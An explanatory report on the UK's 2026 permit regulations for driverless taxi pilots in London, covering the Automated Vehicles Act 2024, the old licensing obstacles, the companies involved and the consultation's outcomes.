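# The UK government's 2026 plan to change the rules for driverless taxi pilots in London

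## What did the government promise, and who is involved?

A driverless taxi, which newspapers often call a robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody on board driving it or ready to take over. Several cities in the United States and China have such services, but as of October 2026 no European city did, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). British ministers want the UK to be among the leaders in the technology. Their main tool is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates a legal framework for vehicles that drive themselves. Much of the Act has yet to take effect, but ministers chose to bring forward the part on passenger services so that companies could run small pilots in London and elsewhere while officials wrote the remaining rules.

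The plan reached a wide audience in late January 2026, when journalists reported that the government would change regulations in the second half of the year so that driverless taxis could operate in London. The government gave no specific date, and the reports do not quite match its own timetable.

### The statement of January 2026

The government "plans to change regulations in the second half of 2026", according to *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026), by the road safety organisation Road Safety GB. The launch dates of Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, would depend on that change. The report covers an event at London's Transport Museum on 28 January, where Waymo showed the electric Jaguar it meant to run in London. Road Safety GB's executive director attended, but the report names no document or official as the source of the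 government's timing. *Waymo's driverless robotaxis will hit London streets later this year*, from the engineering institution IET, has almost the same sentence and adds that the regulations are those under the Automated Vehicles Act.

Lilian Greenwood, the local transport minister, pledged government support for driverless taxi companies. "We're supporting Waymo and other operators through our passenger pilots," she said, and through "pro-innovation regulations" to make self-driving cars a reality on British roads. Sky News' *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the government was "definitely not cutting corners", though it was accelerating. Her pledge did not include a date or a guarantee that any company would get a permit.

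News outlets reported different dates for Waymo's launch. Road Safety GB reported a pilot service in April and a full public opening from as soon as September. Muvija M and Carey (2026), in *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London*, covering a Waymo briefing for Reuters on the same day, reported a fully driverless launch by the fourth quarter, and Sky News was also told "Q4". Waymo may have hoped to open in September while setting the fourth quarter as its target. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, told Sky News that opening to riders depended on government approvals. At that point Waymo had about 24 cars in London, with people driving them to map the streets. It planned to test the cars next with a safety driver, who watches the automated system and is ready to take control at once, and then to start the driverless service in a small area that it did not identify.

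### The decision to bring pilots forward

The promise of pilots in 2026 was more than seven months old by then. When the previous, Conservative government passed the Act in 2024, its ministers had already said cars could be running on UK roads without safety drivers as soon as 2026. The Labour government that followed pushed the date back. Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027* (2025) reported that the Department for Transport (DfT), the ministry in charge, now expected to implement the legislation in the second half of 2027 and was exploring options for "short-term trials and pilots" in the meantime.

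On 10 June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, took up that option. The UK government's announcement, *Driving innovation* (2025), brought pilots of "taxi- and bus-like" services forward by a year, to spring 2026. The pilots would be small and have no safety driver, and the public might be able to book rides through an app. A wider rollout would still have to wait for the full Act in the second half of 2027.

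The press release presented this as settled, but in a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Greenwood (2025) made the faster regulations "subject to the outcome of a consultation". Alexander (2025) told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the consultation ran from 21 July to 28 September.

Ministers gave several reasons for the hurry, and economic growth came first in nearly every document. Greenwood called growth "a top priority" and argued that clear rules would give companies the confidence to invest in Britain. The headline of the press release included a forecast of 38,000 jobs. The next reason was competition with other countries, and Alexander wanted the UK "among the world-leaders". The industry also wanted to move quickly. Gavin Jackson, chief executive of the British self-driving company Oxa, said in the release that Oxa had argued for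 a faster timetable since 2024.

The rest of the government's public case was about safety and access to transport. In its June press release, it argued that automated vehicles never get tired or distracted and do not drink and drive, whereas human error contributes to 88% of road collisions. That figure includes every collision in which a person made some mistake, and nobody gave a figure for the share that an automated vehicle would have avoided. The release also said the vehicles could give more independence to people who cannot drive and bring new transport options to rural areas.

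Ministers also wanted officials to learn from early services, which explains better than the other reasons why they wanted pilots in particular. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's self-driving policy unit, said in its *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) that these services would teach officials about the problems and benefits of the vehicles in use before the full Act took effect. Officials still had to write the permanent rules and had no British driverless service to study.

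### Three dates and what they referred to

The January reports are hard to reconcile with the government's own statements. The UK government's *Next step on the UK rollout of self-driving vehicles* (2025), published on 4 December, scheduled the passenger pilot scheme for "next spring". It did mention the second half of 2026, but as the time for a further consultation, on the draft of the full framework. Three weeks after the Waymo event, the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords, in reply to a question about driverless taxis in London, that the government still intended to introduce the permit scheme in spring 2026 (Hendy, *Taxis*, 2026).

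Waymo seems to have understood it that way too. *London's iconic black cabs face robot competition as Waymo begins trialling robotaxis* (de Kerchove, 2026) quotes Waymo's UK policy head, Ben Loewenstein, as saying that the government was "about to introduce" the legislation under which the company could apply for a permit. Nobody planning to apply in the spring would describe a change due after June in those words. The most likely explanation is that a journalist or press officer confused the date of the consultation with the date of the pilot rules. This is a guess, but the official timetable was consistent before and after the event.

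| Promised date | What it referred to | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | The permit scheme, and the first pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver | UK government, June 2025; UK government, December 2025; Hendy, February 2026 (the scheme only) |
| Second half of 2026 | In the press, the rule change that would let driverless taxis operate in London | Road Safety GB, January 2026 |
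| Second half of 2026 | In the official timetable, a consultation on the drafted full framework | UK government, December 2025 |
| Second half of 2027 | Full implementation, when the rest of the Act takes effect and a wider rollout becomes possible | UK government, June 2025; UK government, December 2025 |

The government's promise for spring 2026 also weakened as the date approached. In June 2025 Greenwood told Parliament that the new rules would help commercial pilots "to be deployed from spring 2026", which suggests cars carrying passengers. By December the government was describing a piloting scheme that would launch in spring, and in February Hendy promised only to introduce a permitting scheme. The promise the government kept was the later one, which was safer because a company can apply to a scheme on the day it opens and still be many months from carrying anyone.

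### Trials, pilots, taxis and private hire

Much of the confusion about who is doing what in London comes from two pairs of words.

The government defines a trial as testing with a safety driver, and a pilot as an early, small-scale service without one. Companies have run trials in Britain since 2015 under existing law and a government code of practice. *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the pilot scheme as the first lawful route for operating without a safety driver. Companies and reporters use the two words loosely. For example, Waymo's "pilot service" for April 2026 was a trial under the government's definitions, because the autonomous driving that began that month was "with trained specialists behind the wheel", according to Waymo's *Autonomous driving in London* (2026).

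The older distinction is between taxis and private hire vehicles (PHVs). A taxi, usually a black cab in London, can pick up passengers who hail it in the street, while a PHV, such as an Uber, must be booked in advance. The Licensed Taxi Drivers Association, which represents black-cab drivers, stressed to de Kerchove that a Waymo car cannot be hailed in the street and so is not a true taxi. The association is right in the ordinary sense of the words, and "driverless private hire car" would be a more exact name for what the companies plan.

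The difference matters less for the new permits. An automated passenger services (APS) permit replaces taxi, private hire vehicle (PHV) or bus licensing for the service it covers. The test under the Act is whether a service *resembles* a taxi or PHV. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles explains this as whether the service would need a taxi or PHV licence if it had a driver. Broadly, that means a vehicle built for fewer than nine passengers, who pay a single fare for the journey.

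### Who decides, and who wants to run the cars

DfT makes the policy and its ministers make the regulations. The transport secretary has the legal power to grant APS permits for taxi-like services in England, but two of the department's agencies do the practical work. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) examines the vehicle. Hendy told the Lords that any car meant for a commercial fleet must undergo a VCA assessment to show that it can safely drive itself at all times. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) receives permit applications, decides them on the transport secretary's behalf and enforces the permits.

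Transport for London (TfL) is the capital's transport authority and licenses its taxis and private hire vehicles. TfL decides whether a conventional minicab firm can operate, but a driverless service needs a permit from DVSA, which can grant it only with TfL's consent. TfL has even less influence over trials. It notes in its guidance that companies do not always need its permission to run one, though it encourages them to let it know. The London Assembly's transport committee wants the power to issue driverless permits moved to TfL.

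The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, acts mainly through TfL. The Mayor's Transport Strategy sets the city's aims for its streets and public transport. The government has accepted that a local authority may take such strategies into account when deciding whether to consent. The Assembly, which Londoners elect separately, scrutinises the Mayor and can make recommendations to TfL and ministers, but it has no vote on a permit.

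Three groups of companies want to run the cars:

- Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer rides in London in 2026, through its own app and with no human behind the wheel.
- Wayve, a British company that has developed its driving software in the UK since 2017, is working with Uber, whose customers book the cars in the Uber app.
- Baidu, the Chinese technology company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has teamed up with both Uber and its rival Lyft, as Fortune (2026) reported.

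Uber is therefore a partner in two of the three.

### A legal route without a driverless service

Simon Lightwood, the roads and buses minister, laid the permit regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026 and announced them in a written statement, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (Lightwood, 2026). They came into force on 15 May. Applications opened a week later, when the UK government said in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) that bookings could be possible "later this year". The rules therefore changed before the date in the January reports and in line with the spring timetable.

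No driverless taxis went into service that spring. The regulations allowed companies to apply for a permit, but an applicant still had to get its vehicle past the VCA, satisfy DVSA about the service and win TfL's agreement. In the May press release, Wayve vice-president Sarah Gates looked forward to bringing a "supervised passenger service" to market that year, which hinted that supervised cars would come first. On 4 September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. The service that Uber and Wayve had opened the day before ran under private hire law, with a licensed driver in every car.

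## Why could a taxi without a driver not operate under the old law?

Driverless taxis in London faced several legal obstacles, although no single law banned them. Parliament and ministers had written several sets of rules, some of them Victorian, for vehicles with a human driver. Under taxi and private hire law, it was unclear whether a company running taxis without drivers needed a licence or could get one. A regulation on unattended vehicles made it an offence to send the car out with nobody in charge of it. General road traffic law put most of its duties on the driver, so it was a poor fit for a car without one.

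### Licences for a driver who is not there

Two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales (together, the Law Commissions), explained the licensing system in *Automated Vehicles* (2019). In England and Wales, a taxi needs one licence for the driver and another for the vehicle. As well as these two, a private hire service needs a licence for the operator, the business that takes the booking. In London, Transport for London (TfL) issues all of them.

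Much of the licensing system depends on there being a driver. The licensing authority must satisfy itself that the driver is suitable, which usually involves a medical standard and a criminal record check. The driver is then mainly responsible for insuring and maintaining the vehicle. A taxi driver also needs a reasonable excuse to refuse a job. Even the design rules for London's black cabs require a partition between driver and passenger. Taxi law has no operator's licence, so without a driver, only the vehicle would be licensed.

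The Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998 defines a private hire vehicle as one "made available with a driver". The Law Commissions thought that this would not appear to cover a service without a human driver. In other respects, private hire law seems a better fit for a service that customers book in an app, and it licenses operators.

The Law Commissions explained in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), that the old law could be read in two ways. On one reading, private hire law does not cover driverless services at all, so a company could run one with no licence and no checks. Minicabs had similarly grown up as unregulated competition to taxis, and London's rules for private hire operators took effect only in January 2001, more than 25 years after Plymouth's. On the other reading, a company that accepts bookings needs a licence but cannot get one because it has no driver,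 so the service would be illegal however safe the car was.

The line between taxis and private hire cars was also uncertain. Only a taxi may "ply for hire", a phrase the legislation does not define. Courts have generally considered whether the vehicle is on view in a way that invites the public to use it. The Law Commissions asked whether a driverless pod waiting outside a railway station, which a passenger could book instantly online, would need a taxi licence, and the answer was unclear.

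Bus licensing can apply to a small vehicle if passengers pay separate fares. The Public Passenger Vehicles Act 1981 requires an operator's licence to carry paying passengers in such a vehicle, but only the "operator" can commit the offence of carrying them without one. The Act defines the operator as the driver or the person the driver works for, so the definition does not fit a vehicle without a driver.

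The old law did not clearly prohibit driverless taxis. According to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), companies can still explore the old licensing routes, though these "may be difficult and cumbersome". The Law Commissions still expected the uncertainty to put some companies off. TfL, which licenses more than 120,000 drivers, told Parliament that the current licensing laws were not fit to manage driverless vehicles, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL warns of major regulatory gaps as autonomous vehicle rollout draws closer* (2025).

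### The rule on unattended vehicles

A more definite obstacle was regulation 107 of *The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986*, which applies to motor vehicles generally. It prohibits leaving a vehicle on a road "not attended by a person licensed to drive it" unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. Emergency vehicles and some vehicles that need the engine to power machinery are exempt.

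Ministers were presumably thinking of drivers who leave the engine running while they go into a shop, but the wording also seems to cover a driverless taxi, which moves through traffic with no licensed driver in attendance. Even if a passenger had a driving licence, the car would still be empty on its way to the next booking.

In *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), DfT gives regulation 107 as its example of a rule that it expects pilot vehicles to break. An operator therefore needs a vehicle special order, which allows a non-compliant vehicle onto the road on conditions. Ministers could have removed this obstacle without a new Act, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 already provides for these orders. An order would not have settled which licence the service needed, or whether one was available.

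### The driver's other duties

Another of the 1986 regulations requires drivers to have "proper control" and to be able to see the road and traffic ahead. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its issues paper *Remote driving*, found no express legal requirement for the driver to be inside the vehicle, but it identified four provisions that could prevent some types of remote driving, including this regulation and regulation 107.

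The driver has many other duties, from keeping to the speed limit to exchanging insurance details after a collision. If a car with no driver goes through a red light, it is hard to say who has broken the law. The Law Commissions did not think a court would regard the company overseeing a driverless car as its driver, so bad driving offences would probably not apply to the company.

Some offences, such as using a vehicle without insurance or in a dangerous condition, apply to anyone who "uses" the vehicle, and courts have sometimes read that word broadly. In a case reported in 1980, a passenger was guilty of an insurance offence because he had helped a friend take the car. A company that owned a driverless taxi and ran it for its own business would probably count as a user, and as registered keeper it could also be liable for parking tickets. The Law Commissions still expected gaps, because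 the criminal law had not been designed for such companies.

Gaps like these would not have stopped a company from operating. If anything, they would have left it without the duties that every minicab driver has. But a minister who waived regulation 107 would have needed another way to impose those duties, and the old law offered no obvious one.

### What companies could do in a trial

DfT reviewed the law in February 2015 and concluded that companies could already test automated vehicles on real roads if they had a test driver. Its first testing code, *The pathway to driverless cars* (2015), repeated this finding. *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) replaced that code, and DfT last updated it in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements.

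According to the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the version in force until that update, a company may test any level of automation on any road without a permit. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and it must have a safety driver, who may be "in or out of the vehicle". The code adds no conditions to those in existing law. Companies may also carry passengers if they follow the ordinary licensing rules. Uber and Wayve's September service shows that a company could sell rides on this basis with a licensed driver in the car.

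The words "or out" seem to allow something closer to a driverless taxi. In principle, a company could test a car with nobody in the driving seat if someone supervised it from a desk. The Law Commissions believed that a person could even drive a car remotely from another country without breaking British law, which they considered a problem.

It would have made a poor business, though, because it would have saved little or nothing on drivers. The remote operator has to watch the road and the vehicle at all times and be ready to intervene even when the system gives no warning, so a taxi firm would still have been paying somebody to concentrate on each car's journey. DfT suggests that companies consider using more than one operator. The firm would also have needed a reliable video link and a plan for losing it.

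The person supervising a trial has the same responsibility for the vehicle as any other driver, so in law the car is not driving itself. DfT's *Code of Practice* on authorisations and exemptions for complex trials says that a vehicle which needs monitoring does not meet the statutory definition of self-driving. In 2023, DfT accepted that some of the more advanced trials companies wanted to run might be "outside of the law", and promised a process to support them.

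### The Law Commissions' review

By then the government had sought a more thorough solution. In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the Law Commissions to review the whole subject. The Commissions held three rounds of consultation and more than 350 meetings, according to the government's policy notes on the *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024). They published 75 recommendations in January 2022.

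The Law Commissions decided early on against extending taxi law to cover driverless cars. Their 2019 paper warned of "regulatory shopping", in which a company chooses the rules it prefers by adding seats or changing how it charges. They also doubted that many of the more than 300 local licensing authorities had the resources to handle the technology. They proposed a single national licensing system for every driverless passenger service.

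By 2022 they still wanted national licences for the companies overseeing driverless vehicles, but they had become more cautious and thought it was too early to write permanent rules for passenger services. There was too little evidence on how to protect people sharing a car with strangers without a driver present. Nor did anyone know how a service would replace the driver who helps an older passenger from the front door to the car, or how to stop empty cars from adding to congestion.

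The Law Commissions therefore recommended "interim passenger permits", which would let companies run services and charge fares while collecting evidence on these questions. A permit would last for a fixed period, with a suggested maximum of three years, and the holder would have no automatic right to renew it. Parliament dropped the word "interim" when it created the permits, but ministers' reasons for the 2026 pilots are very close to those of the Law Commissions.

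### Who replaces the driver under the 2024 Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among several people and companies, in four roles. This applies only once the transport secretary has authorised the vehicle as able to travel safely without anyone controlling or monitoring it.

| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the developer of the automated driving system or the vehicle's manufacturer | How the vehicle drives itself, and whether it continues to meet the required standard |
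| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is fit to drive and in a position to use the controls | Taking over when the system requests it, and matters such as insurance and roadworthiness |
| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed company that oversees journeys with no responsible person in the driving seat | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and maintaining the vehicle |
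| Permit holder | The company that provides the passenger service | Delivering the service and complying with the permit, including its terms on safeguarding and accessibility |

The role of user-in-charge applies mainly to private cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives. The Law Commissions thought it unfair to tell people they could stop paying attention and then blame them for missing something. "Humans either pay attention or they do not," they wrote, as quoted in *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing for the London Assembly (Lewis, 2026).

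A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, and its passengers are not responsible for how it behaves. One company may fill all three of the other roles. Waymo could reasonably apply for all of them, while Wayve and Uber might split them.

Unlike the remote supervisor in a trial, the operator deals with problems when they arise, because an authorised vehicle has to be able to drive without anyone watching it. One employee could presumably look after several cars, which might make a driverless taxi cheaper to run than a minicab.

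### Why the permits could start first

Most of this structure still needs detailed rules. The *Automated Vehicles Bill* contained 35 powers for ministers to set the details later, and the previous government planned to produce the main regulations and guidance between 2024 and 2026. Full implementation is now due in 2027.

Work to implement the Automated Vehicles Act is well behind schedule. The transport secretary will use a statement of safety principles to help decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorise. The previous government expected to consult on a draft in 2024 and put it before Parliament by 2025, but the current government did not open its consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), until 17 June 2026. There can be no authorised self-driving entities until authorisation begins. Officials also have to set up operator licensing, and the government's *Automated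 Vehicles Act implementation programme* includes an independent expert body to investigate incidents.

Ministers could bring Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, on passenger permits, into force without waiting for any of this because section 82 does not require the vehicle to be authorised or the company to have an operator's licence. The section allows a permit for a service in a vehicle "designed or adapted to travel autonomously", or in one that a company is using in a trial to develop such vehicles. The Law Commissions had wanted permits to be available before authorisation, although they expected an unauthorised vehicle to have a safety driver.

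Permits under section 82 have two possible uses. They can replace the ordinary passenger licences, which is available straight away and is what a driverless pilot needed. Once operator licensing exists, a company may also need a permit to meet the conditions of its licence.

However, a permit does not establish that a car can drive itself. Ministers relied on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 for that, the relevant part of which had been in force since April 2021. The Act requires the transport secretary to keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some situations, and it makes the insurer liable for accidents these vehicles cause while driving themselves. The guidance for local authorities describes listing as the method for evaluating vehicles during the pilots. The government intends to replace listing with authorisation in 2027.

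The older Act does not create the roles of self-driving entity or licensed operator, so for now the permit holder and its partners have to do much of the work those roles would cover, including software updates, maintenance and responding to problems. The government expects permits to focus on passengers once those roles exist.

The list had been available for five years when permit applications opened in May 2026, but that summer the law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that there were still no vehicles on it.

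## What did the 2026 regulations change?

Two statutory instruments, laws that ministers make under powers in an Act, took effect on 15 May 2026. SI 2026/437 brought into force the part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 that creates passenger permits. SI 2026/439 set the rules for how long a permit can last and how officials can change or withdraw it.

### Why there were two instruments

Most of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* had no effect when it became law in May 2024. Under section 99, the transport secretary chooses when each part starts and can pick different days for different purposes. Ministers initially brought section 89 into force only for making regulations, from 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* (2026). This let them write the permit rules before anyone could apply for a permit.

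SI 2026/437 then brought into force almost all of Part 5, which contains the permit scheme. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026) lists the exceptions, the most important being section 84, on civil penalties. The instrument also brought into force section 93, which lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about measures such as speed limits so that it can be sent to automated vehicles.

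Starting the permit regulations (SI 2026/439) on the same day made sense because officials could otherwise have granted a permit without having the power to withdraw it. Section 82 lets the transport secretary grant a permit, but under section 89 officials can renew, vary, suspend or withdraw one only in circumstances that regulations specify.

| Source of the rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The 2024 Act | Who grants permits, what services they cover, which licensing laws stop applying, the need for local consent, the duty to publish reports, and the offence of passing on protected information |
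| The permit regulations | The five-year maximum, the renewal window, the grounds and procedure for changing or ending a permit, internal reviews, and exceptions to the information offence |
| Government policy and the conditions of each permit | Shorter permits for pilots, and the licence that a safety driver must hold |

DfT deliberately kept the regulations short. It had considered putting the whole scheme into regulations but preferred a flexible version, with guidance that has no legal force, because it could introduce that faster. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the evidence behind new regulation, rated DfT's case fit for purpose. But its *Automated Passenger Services (APS) permitting* (2025) also called for a fuller comparison of the two versions and suggested that DfT consider whether the flexible one would leave businesses less certain of the rules. It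 probably does, because officials can rewrite guidance without going back to Parliament. That is convenient while they are still learning, but a company planning to invest in a fleet cannot hold officials to the guidance.

### The consultation

The Department for Transport (DfT) published a draft of the regulations for its 2025 consultation, which drew 169 responses. Individuals sent 84 and local authorities 25. Companies developing self-driving technology, passenger transport operators and insurers sent nine each. The percentages in DfT's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) describe only those who chose to reply, so they are a poor guide to public opinion.

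Some respondents objected to the whole idea. London Assembly member Russell (2025) argued in *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme* that supporting automated vehicles "simply bakes in priority for motor vehicles" over other forms of transport. Changing the draft could not have met that objection because Parliament had already created the permits. Most of the other disagreements were about how long permits should last, who should pay for the scheme and who should review officials' decisions. DfT made only one change to the draft, to the rules on sharing information.

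### What a permit covers

Every permit must specify the areas and vehicles it covers, how long it lasts and any conditions. Under section 82 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a condition can restrict the service or impose a duty on the company. A permit for London could, for example, confine the cars to certain boroughs.

Because section 82 extends to vehicles in trials, a company can also apply for a permit for a service with a safety driver. The permit scheme replaces taxi licensing, but at least during the pilots, DfT will require safety drivers in taxi-like services to hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence if they work in a car carrying passengers. The licence makes them eligible for the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers, which 131 of the 140 people who answered the question wanted them to undergo. DfT is using the licence as a stopgap while it looks at changing the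 eligibility rules for those checks.

Section 83 exempts permitted services from the older licensing laws. While a permit holder is providing its service in a permitted vehicle and area, that vehicle does not count "for any purpose" as a taxi, private hire vehicle or bus under the main licensing Acts. If the car carried a paying passenger outside its permitted area, the ordinary licensing laws would apply and the company might be running an unlicensed minicab.

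Section 83 also seems to end the old argument about plying for hire. The rule that only taxis may pick up passengers without a booking should not apply to a car that is legally neither a taxi nor a private hire vehicle. Officials could still require advance booking as a permit condition, and an app-based company may not want to pick up passengers on the street anyway. Black-cab drivers still have reason to check whether the first London permit includes that condition.

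Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick's Warwick Manufacturing Group, wrote in *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) that the regulations provide "a clear legal route" for commercial services. That is fair for passenger licensing, but section 83 does not affect the rule on unattended vehicles, so a driverless car still needs a vehicle special order.

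The regulations apply to bus-like services throughout Great Britain but to taxi-like services only in England, because the Scottish and Welsh governments are responsible for permits for those services in their own countries.

### How long a permit lasts

A permit can last for up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence. Of those who answered, 52% supported that limit and 36% opposed it. Opponents most often wanted permits of a year or less because the technology is changing fast. One private hire operator questioned the need for any limit, pointing out that regulators often grant open-ended licences to water and energy companies.

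For the pilots, DfT partly accepted the first group's position. It will grant initial permits for around 12 to 18 months, which 86 of 137 respondents supported. This shorter term is not in the regulations, so officials can lengthen it without new legislation.

To renew a permit, a company must apply between six and two months before it expires. A company with a one-year permit would therefore apply after six to ten months, possibly with only half a year of service to support its application. One private hire operator wanted the window to run from twelve to six months before expiry, to give companies and officials more time, which would have let a company with a one-year permit apply for renewal from the first day.

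If officials have not decided on a renewal application by the expiry date, the old permit stays valid until they do, up to the five-year maximum. DfT wanted to protect passengers from losing a service because of a slow decision. Of 131 respondents, 62 supported this and 49 opposed it. Some private hire operators and local authorities pointed out that taxi and private hire licences do not continue in this way, and others thought an applicant should not benefit from a delay it had caused.

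In theory, a one-year pilot permit could run for five years if nobody decided the renewal. DfT said its powers to vary, suspend or withdraw permits were sufficient to deal with anyone who used the renewal process in bad faith. But delay is not a listed ground for using those powers, so officials would need to find another ground or refuse the renewal. By contrast, a permit granted for the full five years ends on its last day even if the government caused the delay. DfT advises companies with these permits to talk to local authorities early.

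### Changing or ending a permit

When a permit holder wants to change its permit, for example to add a district or a new model of car, Regulation 6 requires the consenting authority's agreement if the original permit needed it. In London, a company with a small permitted area would therefore need TfL's agreement again to expand it.

Officials can also vary, suspend or withdraw a permit against the holder's wishes. Regulation 5 of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* lists the grounds. Some concern the company, such as breaking a permit condition or making a false statement in its application, even innocently. Officials can also act if a material expectation in the application has not been met, which ought to discourage companies from overselling their plans. The remaining grounds concern what the cars do on the road, and include serious safety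 concerns, serious or repeated disruption to traffic, and unacceptable delay to an emergency worker.

Officials can also act against a permit if the vehicle "commits a traffic infraction". Under regulation 5, this means the vehicle did something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Officials do not have to identify a guilty driver first.

Officials can act on a single vehicle's infractions only if they are serious or repeated. If several vehicles commit the same or similar infractions, officials can act even when each one is minor. This makes sense for cars that share software, since a fault that sends one into a bus lane may do the same to the others. It also gives officials a lot of discretion. A technology industry association asked DfT to clarify what "repeated" meant, and an operator wanted to exclude routine malfunctions, but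 DfT kept its wording.

Under regulation 7, officials must normally tell the permit holder and the consenting authority what they intend to do and why, consider any replies before deciding, and give reasons for their decision. In urgent cases, regulation 8 lets them suspend the permit or vary it temporarily first and hear objections afterwards. They cannot withdraw a permit in this way.

Of those who answered, 81% supported the urgent procedure, but the companies that stood to lose from it were more worried. One technology developer warned that an immediate restriction could have "existential repercussions" for a business and asked for a definition of "urgent". A local authority worried that councils might consider a case urgent when the transport secretary did not, and would have no power to suspend the permit themselves. DfT did not define "urgent" or give councils that power.

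### Reviews by the agency that made the decision

A company has 28 days to request an internal review of a decision to refuse, suspend or withdraw a permit, or of the permit's conditions and limits. DVSA then has 14 days to confirm the request and give an expected completion date. The regulations do not set a deadline for the outcome, although one developer had suggested 21 days.

Several respondents objected that DVSA reviews its own decisions. A private hire operator pointed out that its industry can appeal to a magistrates' court. Another respondent noted that the Law Commissions had recommended a tribunal. DfT answered that an internal review was proportionate for early deployments and that it would reconsider based on experience from the pilots.

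That may be reasonable for a handful of small pilots, but a suspended company could lose money every day while it waited for the agency to reconsider. It could presumably ask the High Court for judicial review, but a judge would mainly consider whether the decision was lawful and would not normally remake it on the merits. The internal review is also open only to applicants and permit holders, so TfL, passengers and local residents cannot use it to challenge a permit condition.

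### Who can see the information

Permit conditions can require a company to share information with public bodies and private businesses. Under the Act, a recipient who passes that information on without authority commits an offence punishable by a fine. Regulation 10 lists the exceptions. The transport secretary can publish factual information about safety incidents if that is in the public interest, and can give information to the police and other prosecutors investigating possible offences. A complaints body can tell passengers what the company said about their complaints.

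DfT made only one change after the consultation, and it was to this regulation. An emergency service had said that operators should explain how to isolate a vehicle's systems and where rescuers can safely cut into it, and that emergency services should be able to share this information with each other. Under the draft, a fire brigade that shared such instructions with an ambulance service might have committed an offence. The final regulations allow wider sharing with emergency responders, including of information that does not relate to safety.

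This correction was sensible but limited. It allows emergency services to pass information on but does not require companies to provide it. DfT hopes that companies will provide it voluntarily at first and says it will consider further rules if they do not.

Other groups got less of what they wanted. Insurers asked DfT to require permit holders to share incident data with them, but DfT left that to insurance contracts. Some lawyers wanted companies to report near misses and errors such as sudden braking. The requirement DfT described covers any "failure or damage affecting safety", which might not include a near miss that left the car undamaged. The trade body techUK worried about duplicated reporting because permits were being introduced before the rest of the Act. DfT promised to avoid duplication once the Act is fully implemented, but that does not help companies running pilots before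 then.

Every permit must require its holder to publish reports on its service, including how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people. DfT suggested that a company might publish an annual report covering safety incidents, complaints, mileage and passenger journeys. If a company doesn't publish required information but has given it to the transport secretary, the government can release it.

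### No fees or fines yet

Companies pay nothing to apply for or hold a permit during the pilots. This was the only proposal for the regulations that more respondents opposed (46%) than supported (40%). Twelve of the 17 local authorities that answered were against it, most often because they were worried about paying for the work of considering requests for consent. A trade journal thought it unfair that multinational companies would pay nothing while competing with taxi and private hire firms that pay for their licences.

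DfT said it could not set an accurate fee until it knew what the scheme cost to run. It plans to consult on a fee structure and introduce charges alongside or after full implementation. Until then, taxpayers will pay DVSA's costs. The costs are uncertain, but that does not resolve the complaint about fairness. DfT could have charged a temporary flat fee, even if it did not cover the full cost.

DVSA's inability to fine companies under the scheme may matter more. Section 84 would let officials penalise a company that breaches an obligation in its permit, but it is not yet in force, and DfT says monetary penalties will have to wait for the full Act. One respondent argued that a fine would suit a minor infraction, such as entering a yellow box junction before the exit is clear, better than a change to the company's permit. For now, DVSA can add a permit condition, reduce the permitted area or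 suspend the service. Suspension is a severe penalty for blocking a junction, so small breaches may go unpunished.

### Parliament's role

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that SI 2026/439 went through the "made negative" procedure. Under this procedure, a minister signs regulations before presenting them to Parliament, and they take effect on the chosen date without a vote. Either House can annul them afterwards, normally within 40 days, not counting longer breaks when neither is sitting. Lightwood presented these regulations to Parliament 22 days before they took effect, and neither House annulled them.

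The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee drew the regulations to the special attention of the House on 19 May. It published its *2nd Report* (2026) on 22 May, the day that pilot applications opened. The committee's broadest ground for drawing attention to an instrument is that it is politically or legally important, or raises policy questions likely to interest the House, so the committee's attention does not by itself mean that an instrument is defective. This ground is the most likely reason here, since the regulations helped to create a national alternative to local licensing for driverless cars. The regulations had already been law for a week, so the Lords could still debate or annul them, but it was too late to improve them before they took effect.

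### After May

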